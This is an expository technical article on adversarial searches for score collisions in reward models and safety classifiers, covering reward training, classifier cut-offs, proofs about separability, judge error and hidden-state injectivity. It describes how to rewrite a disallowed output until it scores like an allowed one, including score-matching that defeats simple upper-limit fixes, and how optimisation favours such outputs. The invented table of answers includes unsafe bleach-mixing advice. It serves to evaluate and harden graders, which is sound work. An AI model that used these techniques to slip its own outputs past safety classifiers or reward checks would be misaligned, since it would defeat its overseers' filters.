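# Adversarial Search for Score Collisions in Reward Models and Safety Classifiers

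## Reward models, safety classifiers and what it means for two outputs to share a score

Developers commonly use a second model to grade the text a language model writes in answer to a prompt. If the grader is a reward model, it assigns each answer a number that estimates how good people would find it. If it is a safety classifier, it assigns a probability that the answer breaks a content policy. Either grader reduces a whole passage to one number. A score collision is a pair of outputs, one acceptable and one not, that receive the same number. In an adversarial search for collisions, a program starts from an output that ought to fail and rewrites it, using the score as a guide, until it scores like an output that ought to pass. Researchers can use the search to learn which differences between good and bad outputs a grader misses.

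### How a reward model arrives at a score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark a single answer out of ten, so developers train reward models on comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard build. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token (tokens are the words and word fragments that such models process) into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Each training example holds a prompt, an answer y⁺ that a judge preferred and an answer y⁻ that the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, connects the numbers to the preferences. It gives every contestant a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning equal to the contestant's share of the two strengths. Writing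 strength as exp(r) turns that share into

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

and training minimises the average, over all the comparisons, of the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is about 0.13 when the answer the judge preferred leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when the preferred answer trails by 2 points. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

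The best-known use of a reward model is policy optimisation, which means training a language model by reinforcement learning so that its outputs earn a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Other uses avoid the compute needed for this training by leaving the language model unchanged. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In guided decoding, the reward steers the choice of each next token. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model trained on complete answers can give unfinished answers any score. A collision between two unfinished answers is therefore no evidence against an ordinary reward model,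 so a search has to score finished text.

### How a safety classifier arrives at a score

Many safety classifiers are themselves language models that answer a yes-or-no question. *ShieldGemma* (2024), from a team at Google, shows the pattern: the classifier receives the user's question, the answer and one written rule, together with a request to say whether the answer violates the rule. Its next token is Yes or No, and the score is the probability of Yes as a share of the two. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and *TWGuard* (2026) turns the probability of that token into a score. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write the same quantity as

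p(unsafe) = exp(u) / ( exp(u) + exp(v) ),

where u and v are the classifier's raw outputs, or logits, for the tokens "unsafe" and "safe". The operator picks a cut-off and treats every text at or above it as unsafe.

Operators can set the cut-off in several ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two. The first maximises the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through. The second is more cautious and puts the cut-off at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every harmful text in the collection used to set it, but there is no guarantee that it will catch harmful texts outside that collection, which are the ones an adversarial search is meant to find.

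Systems also differ in what happens when a score passes the cut-off. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag whose cut-off is internal to the service. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) mentions that filtering outputs, flagging accounts or blocking responses may follow. In Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifier scores an answer while the language model is still writing it, and the stream stops at the first token where the score passes the cut-off. A complete answer gets through only if no token triggers a stop, so the scores of unfinished text matter, unlike with an ordinary reward model.

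### Who decides what is allowed

A *scorer* is any model that maps a prompt x and an output y to a number s(x, y), with higher values for better outputs. For a reward model, s is r, and for a safety classifier, s is 1 − p(unsafe). A *reference judge* outside the scorer sorts the possible outputs for each prompt into an *allowed class* and a *disallowed class*. The judge may be a person, a written rule or a stronger model. ShieldGemma's developers used a written policy and the majority vote of three human raters.

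Changing the judge's standard can create or remove a collision even if the scorer stays the same. Ding and colleagues sorted texts into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme, and defined three platform standards. The strict platform allows only benign texts, the moderate platform allows benign and low-severity texts, and the loose platform allows benign, low-severity and moderate-severity texts. Suppose two outputs have equal scores, but one is of low severity and the other of moderate severity. They collide only on the moderate platform, because the strict platform forbids both and the loose platform allows both.

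Judges also make mistakes. In the same project, a language model proposed a category and severity for each text, which human annotators then checked. The model's labels matched the humans' on only 63.2% of prompt–response pairs. Anyone who reports a collision therefore has to show that the labels are reliable, and a single automatic judge is weak evidence of that.

### Four relations between two outputs

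Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach with vinegar to clean a bathroom. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, so the judge allows any output that tells the user not to mix them. The table gives five invented outputs with invented scores from a safety classifier that accepts any output scoring 0.50 or above.

| | Output | Class | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "No. Together they release chlorine gas. Use one, rinse well, then use the other." | allowed | 0.94 |
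| B | "No, don't." | allowed | 0.62 |
| C | "Sure, tip them both in." | disallowed | 0.21 |
| D | "Yes, but wear gloves and read both labels." | disallowed | 0.62 |
| E | "Yes. Safety comes first, so open a window and measure each one carefully." | disallowed | 0.93 |

An *exact collision* is a pair of outputs, one allowed and one disallowed, with the same score, such as B and D. A *near collision* is a pair of this kind whose scores differ by no more than a stated tolerance, such as A and E at a tolerance of 0.02. An *inversion* is a disallowed output that scores higher than an allowed one, as E does compared with B. A *threshold failure* is a single disallowed output on the accepted side of the cut-off in use. D and E are both threshold failures, while C is disallowed and correctly falls on the rejected side.

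These relations overlap, but they can also occur separately. If the operator raises the cut-off to 0.70, D is no longer a threshold failure, but it still collides with B, and the classifier now rejects B, which is a correct but curt answer. Conversely, if C, D and E had all scored 0.55, the classifier would accept all three without a collision on any of them, even at a tolerance of 0.02. In that case the score would be working correctly and the cut-off would be badly placed.

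A near collision is only meaningful with a stated tolerance and scale. On a probability scale, moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by only 0.04, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two rewards into the predicted probability that a judge would prefer each answer. Equal rewards correspond to 50% each, and a gap of 0.1 corresponds to 52.5% against 47.5%.

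Published work does not always use these categories. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on a reward model as a success if the model ranks two answers in the opposite order from a "gold" reward, which comes from a simulated ideal model, a language model or human judges. This is an inversion, but the gold reward only ranks the answers, so the one it ranks lower might still be tolerable. That makes the criterion easier to meet than one with a fixed disallowed class.

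### Why rewards compare only within one prompt

All five outputs in the table answer the same prompt. This was convenient for a classifier but would be necessary for a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer to one prompt 3.1 and the rejected answer 1.1, and scores the preferred and rejected answers to a second prompt −0.4 and −2.4. Both gaps are 2. Adding 1.5 to the score of every answer to the second prompt changes these two scores to 1.1 and −0.9. The gap is still 2, and every predicted preference and the loss stay the same. But the preferred answer to the second prompt now has the same score as the rejected answer to the first. The addition created this apparent collision, and a different constant would remove it.

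For any function c(x) of the prompt alone, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) produce identical preference probabilities, because c(x) cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent and show that they also lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective. The best policy stays the same because c(x) changes the expected reward for prompt x by the same amount whatever the language model writes. For the same reason, c(x) doesn't affect which answer best-of-N sampling selects.

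A trained reward model is one network with shared parameters, so its scores for different prompts are far from random relative to each other and may well show sensible patterns when plotted. The comparisons in the training data do not establish that those patterns are meaningful. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes scores as comparable between items connected by similar training comparisons, so if raters never compared poems with code, there is no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

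Some developers shift the rewards so that they average zero for every prompt, a practice that Rafailov and colleagues mention. This fixes the constant c(x) by convention. A reward of zero then means an average answer to that prompt, which may be fine for one prompt and dangerous for another. Bukharin and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each prompt, equal to the average reward of the starting model's own answers. This threshold shifts with c(x), so comparing rewards against it remains valid. A single threshold for all prompts would not shift with c(x), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for an extra calibration step before using rewards for safety gating.

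A safety classifier's scores are comparable across prompts because each training label marks a single text as "safe" or "unsafe". Adding a constant to p(unsafe) for every answer to a prompt would therefore change the loss. The operator also applies one cut-off to all prompts, so collisions across prompts are real collisions for a classifier: an answer that should be allowed and an answer to another prompt that should be blocked get the same decision if they share a score. The scores can still be poor, however. When Ding and colleagues retuned the cut-off of one classifier, Qwen3Guard, for each level of strictness, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms) still fell by 19.2% from the strict setting to the loose one.

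### How collisions differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly to alter its true class, but enough to change the model's output sharply. For example, a classifier may mislabel a photograph of a dog after a little noise is added, because it is too sensitive to the change. A collision is the opposite fault, in which the model gives inputs from different classes scores that don't reflect the difference. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020), which studies models that judge whether two texts mean the same, describes collisions as the inverse of adversarial examples because dissimilar inputs produce similar outputs.

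The precise definitions come from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which studies image classifiers. Let F(z) be the list of logits that a network computes for an image z, one for each class, and let o(z) be the class that an oracle, such as a human, would assign. The *logit pre-image* of z is the set of all images z* with F(z*) = F(z). An *invariance-based adversarial example* is a different image z* in that set with o(z*) ≠ o(z), so the true class changes while the logits stay the same. The paper also allows the definition to use a hidden layer or the final decision (the class with the largest logit) in place of the logits. For a scorer that outputs a single number, the counterpart of the logit pre-image is a *level set*, the set of all inputs that receive a particular score. An exact collision is a level set with members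 from both classes.

They contrast this with the *perturbation-based* kind, in which an algorithm changes the input so that the decision changes and is wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same input can fit both descriptions, depending on the starting point. Output E in the table is an example. If the starting point is C, the class stays the same and the decision flips from reject to accept, so E is a perturbation-based example. If the starting point is A, the decision stays the same and the class flips, so E is an invariance-based example at the level of the decision. (E misses the definition at the level of the score by 0.01, but D meets it in full when the starting point is B.) With a limit on size, an output may fit only one description, because it can differ by a few words from one starting point and by a whole paragraph from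 the other.

### The two forms of the search

A collision search can be set up in two ways, which differ in their starting point. Both use a fixed prompt x, a fixed allowed output a and a fixed tolerance ε.

One way to search for a collision is to keep the output's class fixed while changing its score. The search starts from a disallowed output and looks, among outputs that the judge still places in the disallowed class, for a y that minimises |s(x, y) − s(x, a)|. It succeeds once the difference is at most ε. To find an inversion or a threshold failure, the searcher instead raises s(x, y) until it passes s(x, a) or the cut-off. Song and colleagues pose their problem in this form, as maximising a similarity score over texts unrelated to the original.

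The search can instead hold the score nearly fixed and change the class. It starts from a, keeps |s(x, y) − s(x, a)| ≤ ε throughout, and changes the text until the judge labels it disallowed. Bukharin and colleagues use a similar method, keeping the reward above the prompt's threshold while lowering the score of a second reward model, which serves as a proxy for true quality.

For a given a and ε, both forms accept exactly the same outputs, but they differ in what the program needs at each step. Changing the score requires only the scorer, which takes little compute to run and, for someone with access to its weights, supplies gradients that point towards higher scores. Changing the class requires a signal from the judge. A human judge cannot answer thousands of queries an hour, so researchers use a model instead, and its errors affect the search. Keeping the class fixed is also difficult,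 because the easiest way to raise the score of a bad answer is often to make the answer better. A program that rewrites "Yes, but wear gloves" as "No, and wear gloves anyway" has not found a collision, because the new output is allowed and deserves its good score.

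## What a single collision proves about separability

A set of outputs is *separable by score* if some rule that uses only the score can classify every output correctly. A single pair of outputs may disprove separability, or only a narrower claim about cut-offs, depending on how the two scores compare. In the proofs that follow, a is an allowed output and d is a disallowed output for the same prompt x.

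### Three refutations

Suppose the pair is an inversion, so that s(x, d) > s(x, a), and take any rule that accepts outputs scoring t or more. If the rule rejects a, it makes an error. If it accepts a, then s(x, d) > s(x, a) ≥ t, so it also accepts d, which is an error. Every value of t therefore produces at least one error. A separate cut-off for each prompt doesn't help, because a and d answer the same prompt.

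An inversion does not necessarily rule out score-based rules other than a single threshold. In the bleach example, the disallowed output E scores 0.93, while the allowed outputs B and A score 0.62 and 0.94. A rule that accepts only the scores 0.62 and 0.94 would be impractical, but it would sort these three correctly using only the score. A more sensible rule would accept every score between a lower and an upper limit, but no such rule works here, because any interval that contains 0.62 and 0.94 also contains 0.93. If E had scored 0.97, the example would still be an inversion, but an upper limit of 0.95 would have excluded E.

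An exact collision refutes all of these rules. Let s(x, a) = s(x, d) = c. A rule that sees only the score is a function g of that score, so it returns g(c) for both outputs and either wrongly accepts d or wrongly rejects a. This holds for any g, including one that is non-monotone, differs for each prompt, or is a neural network trained on scores. Recalibration fails for the same reason, since replacing s by h(s) gives both outputs the score h(c). Randomising also fails. If the rule accepts a score of c with probability q, it wrongly rejects a with probability 1 − q and wrongly accepts d with probability q, and these always add up to 1. Kaur (2026) applies the same principle to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Processing a result cannot add information about its cause (the data processing inequality), so no rescoring of a test result can raise the evidence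 it carries.

A near collision rules out only decision rules too coarse to use the gap between the two scores. A rule that rounds scores to one decimal place treats A (0.94) and E (0.93) alike and gets one of them wrong, while a cut-off at 0.935 separates them. For rules in between, suppose the probability of acceptance changes by at most L per unit of score, and the scores of a and d differ by δ. If a should be accepted and d rejected, the chance of rejecting a plus the chance of accepting d is at least 1 − Lδ. With L = 5 and δ = 0.01, the two error rates add up to at least 0.95. The bound does not apply to a hard cut-off, because the probability of acceptance jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and no finite L exists.

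Equal scores within one class are harmless. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, has a "Ties" subset for questions with several correct answers. A model does well on this subset if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

### Matching a score instead of maximising it

Most published searches push the score up and stop when it passes a reference. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) count a success when an edited version of a rejected response outscores the preferred response to the same prompt. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) count a success when a response outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Both criteria find inversions, in which a worse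 response outscores a better one. These results alone show that no minimum score can separate the better responses from the worse ones, but they don't exclude rules that also set a maximum score.

The difference matters because a maximising search tends to overshoot the scores of good answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish averaged +43.78, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers. An upper limit of +40 would reject a text with the average gibberish score and still accept the two GPT-5 answers the paper prints for that reward model (+28.75 and +30.63). A developer could quickly add such a limit and report the problem as fixed.

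A search that aims at an allowed score, c = s(x, a), leaves no room for that repair. The searcher minimises the squared difference

(s(x, y) − c)²

over disallowed outputs y. The gradient is 2(s − c) times the gradient of the score, so it pushes the score up when y is below the target, pushes it down when y is above, and vanishes when they are equal. This takes no more access to the scorer than maximising does. Jacobsen and colleagues used the same kind of objective against an image classifier, minimising the mean squared error between the logits of two images. They had 1,000 logits to match at once, whereas a scorer has one number. On the other hand, pixels change smoothly and text changes a whole token at a time, so a search over text can jump across c without landing on it.

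Using many allowed outputs as targets makes an exact match more likely. Even without one, finding a disallowed output that scores between the lowest and highest allowed scores for the prompt refutes every rule that accepts an interval of scores.

### Conditions for a valid collision

The proofs assume that d is disallowed and that the searcher's reported scores are correct. Optimisation makes both assumptions less reliable.

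The first danger is that the search changes the text's true class. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, changed the verdicts of misinformation classifiers by swapping and deleting words, with an automatically measured success rate above 99%. Human reviewers read a subset of the altered texts and found that only 7% kept their original meaning, 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. The subset came from a single fact-checking dataset and mostly from attacks on the hardest target, so the share that kept its meaning may be higher elsewhere. But *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), which describes a rival entry in the same competition, reports that only 11% of its texts kept their meaning by manual scoring. About a quarter of the changes its team examined were negations. One turned a false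 statement that the film *Grease* had no soundtrack into a true statement that it had one, so a classifier that changes its verdict is right to do so. The automatic similarity measure averaged over sentences, so one reversed sentence among six hardly changed it.

Whether gibberish counts as disallowed depends on what the scorer is for. A string of random fragments is not a helpful answer, so it stays disallowed for a reward model. But if a search turns dangerous instructions into fragments that nobody could follow, the result is no longer harmful, and a safety classifier should pass it. The same string can therefore be a valid collision for a reward model but not for a safety classifier.

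*EST-PRM* (2026) gives a good model of how to check. The team attacked process reward models, which grade a chain of reasoning step by step, with edits meant to leave its correctness unchanged. Three expert annotators examined 500 attacked chains without knowing the type of attack or the scores, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). The team removed chains flagged as invalid and analyzed the remaining 4,687 of 5,000.

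An automatic judge is a poor substitute on this kind of text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic safety judges with 6,642 human-checked labels on outputs from attacked language models and found accuracy close to chance. For one judge, JailJudge, the area under the ROC curve on outputs of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing, so changing its threshold would not have made it accurate. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The sample held only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which makes it harder than ordinary traffic, but an automated collision search also reports outputs that a judge has flagged.

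The longer a search runs, the more likely it is that a judge's error will produce a false collision. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of allowed outputs as disallowed, independently each time, and the search submits 500 allowed outputs that match the target score. The chance of at least one false collision is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Kaur shows that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that it is real by 1/ε, where ε is the false-positive probability of the whole procedure. At ε = 0.993 the factor is 1.007, which is almost no evidence. Fresh labels from people who see only the final candidates lower ε again.

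For reward models trained on comparisons, both outputs must also answer the same prompt, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that for five of six reward models, a raw threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in a second dataset. Part of that rise may reflect better responses in the second dataset. Scores do carry some information across prompts, since subtracting each prompt's average score led all six models to select less helpful responses. That tendency is a reason to use such scores for picking training data, but it isn't enough for a proof about one pair. For models trained by regression on absolute ratings, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does change the loss, so comparing scores across prompts has at least some basis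 in the training data.

Finally, the scores must be reproducible. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found that answer scores from the language model Qwen3-4B moved in steps of 0.125, and that processing eight texts together instead of one at a time shifted them by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. Rerunning the same batch gave identical scores, so a repeat run would not have exposed the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results under bfloat16 also vary with the type and number of graphics processors, and that they vary much less in a 32-bit format.

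Low-precision numbers can also create ties that the model did not produce. If the log-odds of "safe" are 7 for one text and 12 for another, their safety scores are 0.9991 and 0.999994. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so both scores round to exactly 1. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, found many such ties in models that rank search results. Converting only the last scoring step to 32 bits cut the resulting uncertainty in one model's ranking quality from 25.59 points to 1.13. The collision is real for an operator who sees only the rounded score, but it comes from the number format and is easy to fix. A searcher who reports an exact collision should therefore give the unrounded logits and the batch size, and score each text alone as well as in a batch.

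None of this matters much for average performance. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three reward models in 32 bits on different hardware, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. Even with a correlation that high, any particular tie could appear or disappear.

### One collision against ten thousand ordinary outputs

A developer tests a safety classifier on 10,000 allowed and 10,000 disallowed outputs. Every allowed output scores at least 0.70, every disallowed one scores at most 0.40, and the cut-off is 0.50. The ROC curve plots the share of allowed outputs accepted against the share of disallowed outputs accepted as the cut-off varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random allowed output outscores a random disallowed one, counting ties as half. In this test the area is 1, the best possible value.

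A search then finds a new disallowed output that scores 0.80, exactly the score of one of the allowed outputs. The curve does not change, because the developer computed it from the original 20,000 outputs. Even adding the new output to the test set would barely change the area under the curve. If 3,000 allowed outputs score below 0.80, the area falls from 1 to 0.99997. But the statements "no disallowed output passes" and "some cut-off separates the classes" are now both false.

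Both results are correct. The test estimates how often the classifier fails on outputs drawn the same way as the test set. With no failures in 10,000 disallowed outputs, the true rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. The collision concerns every possible output, however unlikely, and doesn't show how often the classifier fails.

Kaur's calculations show that a single failure can refute the claim that a model never fails while supporting the claim that it rarely does. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts finds exactly one harmful output. That result favours the lower rate by a factor of almost 7, since the higher rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average.

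### When rarity stops protecting

A low rate is some comfort only while the number of samples is small. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being disallowed and passing the classifier, the chance of at least one such failure in a million independent samples is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

and in three million samples it is about 95%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use these figures for a model that answers a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is one a day, but some days have several and 37% have none.

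They also tested how repeated sampling affects language models with no filter. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and drew 10,000 answers to each request from each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one answer labeled harmful rose from 1.6%, when the model gave only its most likely answer, to 74.0%. An automatic judge labeled the answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. It probably errs less often than that on ordinary refusals, since only 17.9% of requests drew a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B, but judge error could still explain some of the rise for Llama.

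An average failure rate can also hide a few prompts on which failure is common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore looks at the highest failure probabilities across queries. The 99th percentile suggests the highest failure probability to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile suggests the highest among 10,000, so the expected maximum rises as users send more queries.

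### Why an optimiser treats ties and inversions differently

Independent sampling doesn't select for outputs that fool the scorer, but policy optimisation does if the scorer ranks them higher. Moving a small amount of probability p from a to d changes the expected reward by p · (r(x, d) − r(x, a)). This change is zero for a tie and positive for an inversion.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect without removing it. If π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

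π(d | x) / π(a | x) = ( π₀(d | x) / π₀(a | x) ) · exp( (r(x, d) − r(x, a)) / β ).

For a tie, the exponential equals 1, so an output that began a million times less likely than a stays a million times less likely. If d starts out equally unlikely but scores 2 points higher than a, and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 485 million, and d ends up about 485 times more likely than a. These ratios hold for the theoretically optimal policy. In real training, the model learns only from outputs it samples, and it may never sample d.

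In best-of-N sampling, an inverted output beats the allowed one whenever both are among the N candidates. If the two tie, the outcome depends on how the software happens to order them. Yang and colleagues found that retrieval evaluations left tied documents in their original order, which inflated one model's measured quality by 9.08 points, probably because relevant documents tended to come first in the data.

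A filter with one cut-off creates many ties, because it treats all accepted outputs the same. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model only to avoid the filter leaves its outputs close to the cut-off, where the classifier is least reliable. They propose rewarding distance from the cut-off instead. Their proof assumes that outputs with higher unsafe scores are, on average, more likely to be unsafe, which a single collision does not contradict. But the reward does not protect against confident mistakes. With a cut-off of 0.50, the disallowed output E (0.93) would earn a distance bonus of 0.43, and the allowed output B (0.62) only 0.12.

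### What a collision leaves open

The proofs cover rules whose only input is the score. A reward model's final linear layer computes r = w · h + b from the hidden state vector h, with w and b fixed. Two outputs with hidden states h₁ and h₂ collide when w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0, which means the difference between the states is at right angles to w. The states can still be far apart, and a linear layer with a different w could then separate them. Whether different texts always produce different hidden states (injectivity) is a separate question.

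Jacobsen and colleagues show that a network can preserve information that its output doesn't use. They trained an invertible network to tell which of two concentric spheres, in 100 dimensions, a point lay on. Invertibility guaranteed that the network kept all the information in its input, but its decision used only a few of its final variables. Although it classified every test point correctly, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the unused variables, did not have this weakness. The design of an ordinary scorer does not guarantee that such information survives.

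A different scorer might also separate the pair, but this needs checking, because scorers can fail on the same inputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each judge on outputs that all the other judges had mislabelled. One judge's accuracy fell to 17%, where guessing gives 50%.

### Collisions that no scorer could avoid

Sometimes the task itself makes errors unavoidable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2026) defines a *class collision* as the same input appearing with different labels. Its example is two patients with identical vital signs and symptoms, one with multiple sclerosis and the other with a vitamin B12 deficiency. No classifier given only those signs and symptoms can be right about both. A task's Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on it, is above zero only if class collisions are possible.

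The same thing can happen to a safety classifier. Suppose an operator allows instructions for opening a particular lock only when the reader is a locksmith, but the classifier's input contains only the prompt and the answer. If 80% of readers are locksmiths, the best possible rule accepts the text and is wrong 20% of the time. Friedbaum and colleagues record such confusion in a *collision matrix*, where each entry S(i, j) is the probability that an input first seen in class i would belong to class j if it turned up again. For the lock instructions, S(allowed, disallowed) is 0.2 and S(disallowed, allowed) is 0.8. A better classifier with the same input would not change these numbers, but adding whether the reader is a locksmith to the input would reduce both to zero.

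Exact repeats are rare in most datasets, so Friedbaum and colleagues estimate the matrix with a model that predicts whether two inputs belong to the same class. Someone auditing a scorer can collect repeats directly by having the reference judge label the same text several times, or by having several raters label it, with only the information that the scorer receives. If the labels for a and d are stable and differ from each other, the collision is a fault in the scorer. If the label for d keeps changing, the pair does not show a fault in the scorer, and the operator needs a clearer policy or a scorer with more context.

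## Mathematical results: whether collisions exist and whether they can be found

A scorer that reports its score in 16 bits can give at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different scores. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3.1's, can produce 128,000² ≈ 16.4 billion different two-token responses to a prompt. That is an average of at least 250,000 responses per score, so at least 250,000 responses must share the same score.

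Higher precision only slightly raises the response length at which collisions become unavoidable. A 32-bit score has about 4.3 billion possible values, but there are about 2.1 quadrillion three-token responses, or roughly 488,000 per value. Most of these short responses are nonsense, but sensible responses also outnumber the available scores. A sensible answer with 40 places where the writer could choose between two equally good wordings has 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion versions, about 17 million for every 16-bit score. Safety classifiers have even fewer scores available because they report probabilities. The bfloat16 format has only 128 values from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

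A collision requires two outputs with the same score, one from each class. A scorer that gives 1 to every allowed output and 0 to every disallowed one has billions of ties but no collisions. In general, a scorer has no exact collisions if and only if the classes are separable by score, meaning that a lookup table from scores to classes would sort every output correctly. Counting outputs and scores can't show whether a scorer meets this condition.

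To avoid every exact collision, a scorer has to keep allowed and disallowed responses apart in all 65,536 groups, which is a demanding condition. If it assigned scores at random and 1% of responses were disallowed, the chance that a group of 250,000 responses contained no disallowed ones would be 0.99²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹¹. Training makes a real scorer far better than random, but a single mixed group still produces a collision.

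### Why different texts get different hidden states

A scorer built on a language model has much more room before its last layer, where it represents the text as a hidden state with thousands of coordinates. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in this space collisions essentially don't happen. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Let r(s; θ) be the state at the last token of a text s, where θ stands for all the model's parameters after some fixed number of training steps. Then, with probability 1 over the random starting values of the parameters,

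s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all texts up to the model's maximum length. A map with this property is called injective.

The proof starts with two fixed texts and the squared distance between their states,

h(θ) = ‖ r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ) ‖².

The texts collide exactly at the parameter values where h(θ) = 0. The parts of a transformer (embeddings, attention, layer normalisation, smooth activation functions) are all real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, y − x² is zero only on a parabola, and a point picked at random from a square has probability 0 of landing on that curve.

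To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting that separates the two texts. If the texts differ at the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters that make the last state just the token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can carry the first differing token's identity to the last position. Since there are finitely many pairs of texts, the parameter settings at which any pair collides still have no volume in total, so a random initialisation avoids them all with probability 1.

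Training might still move the parameters into the collision set. One step of gradient descent on a loss L with step size η is the map

φ(θ) = θ − η ∇L(θ).

The determinant of the step's Jacobian measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes around θ. This determinant is also real-analytic and is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can be zero only on a set of zero volume. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot reduce it to zero volume. The parameters therefore still have probability 0 of lying in the collision set after one step. The same argument applies to each later step, so the probability remains 0 after any finite number of steps.

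The theorem has exceptions. Someone can deliberately create collisions by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the proof does not cover activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out the more basic problem that computers store parameters with finite precision, so the possible parameter values form a grid. Because this grid has no volume, the theorem strictly describes only an idealised model, and evidence about real models has to come from tests.

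### Tests on trained language models

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted a collision when all coordinates agreed to within a small numerical tolerance, and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.620 apart. In the first layer, the minimum distance was 0.001, still far above the paper's threshold of 10⁻⁶.

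They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model and again no collision. That fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt. But GPT-2 Small, the other model in this test, has 50,257 tokens, which would give about 12.6 billion pairs in total. The arithmetic also implies that the two texts in each pair differed only in their last token.

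Another of their experiments is closer to what a scorer does. They wrote pairs of prompts that lead to the same next word, such as the same translation exercise written once with arrows and once with colons. The answers were identical, but the final-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were always at least 4.2 apart. A model can thus give the same output from clearly different states, as a scorer does when two inputs collide.

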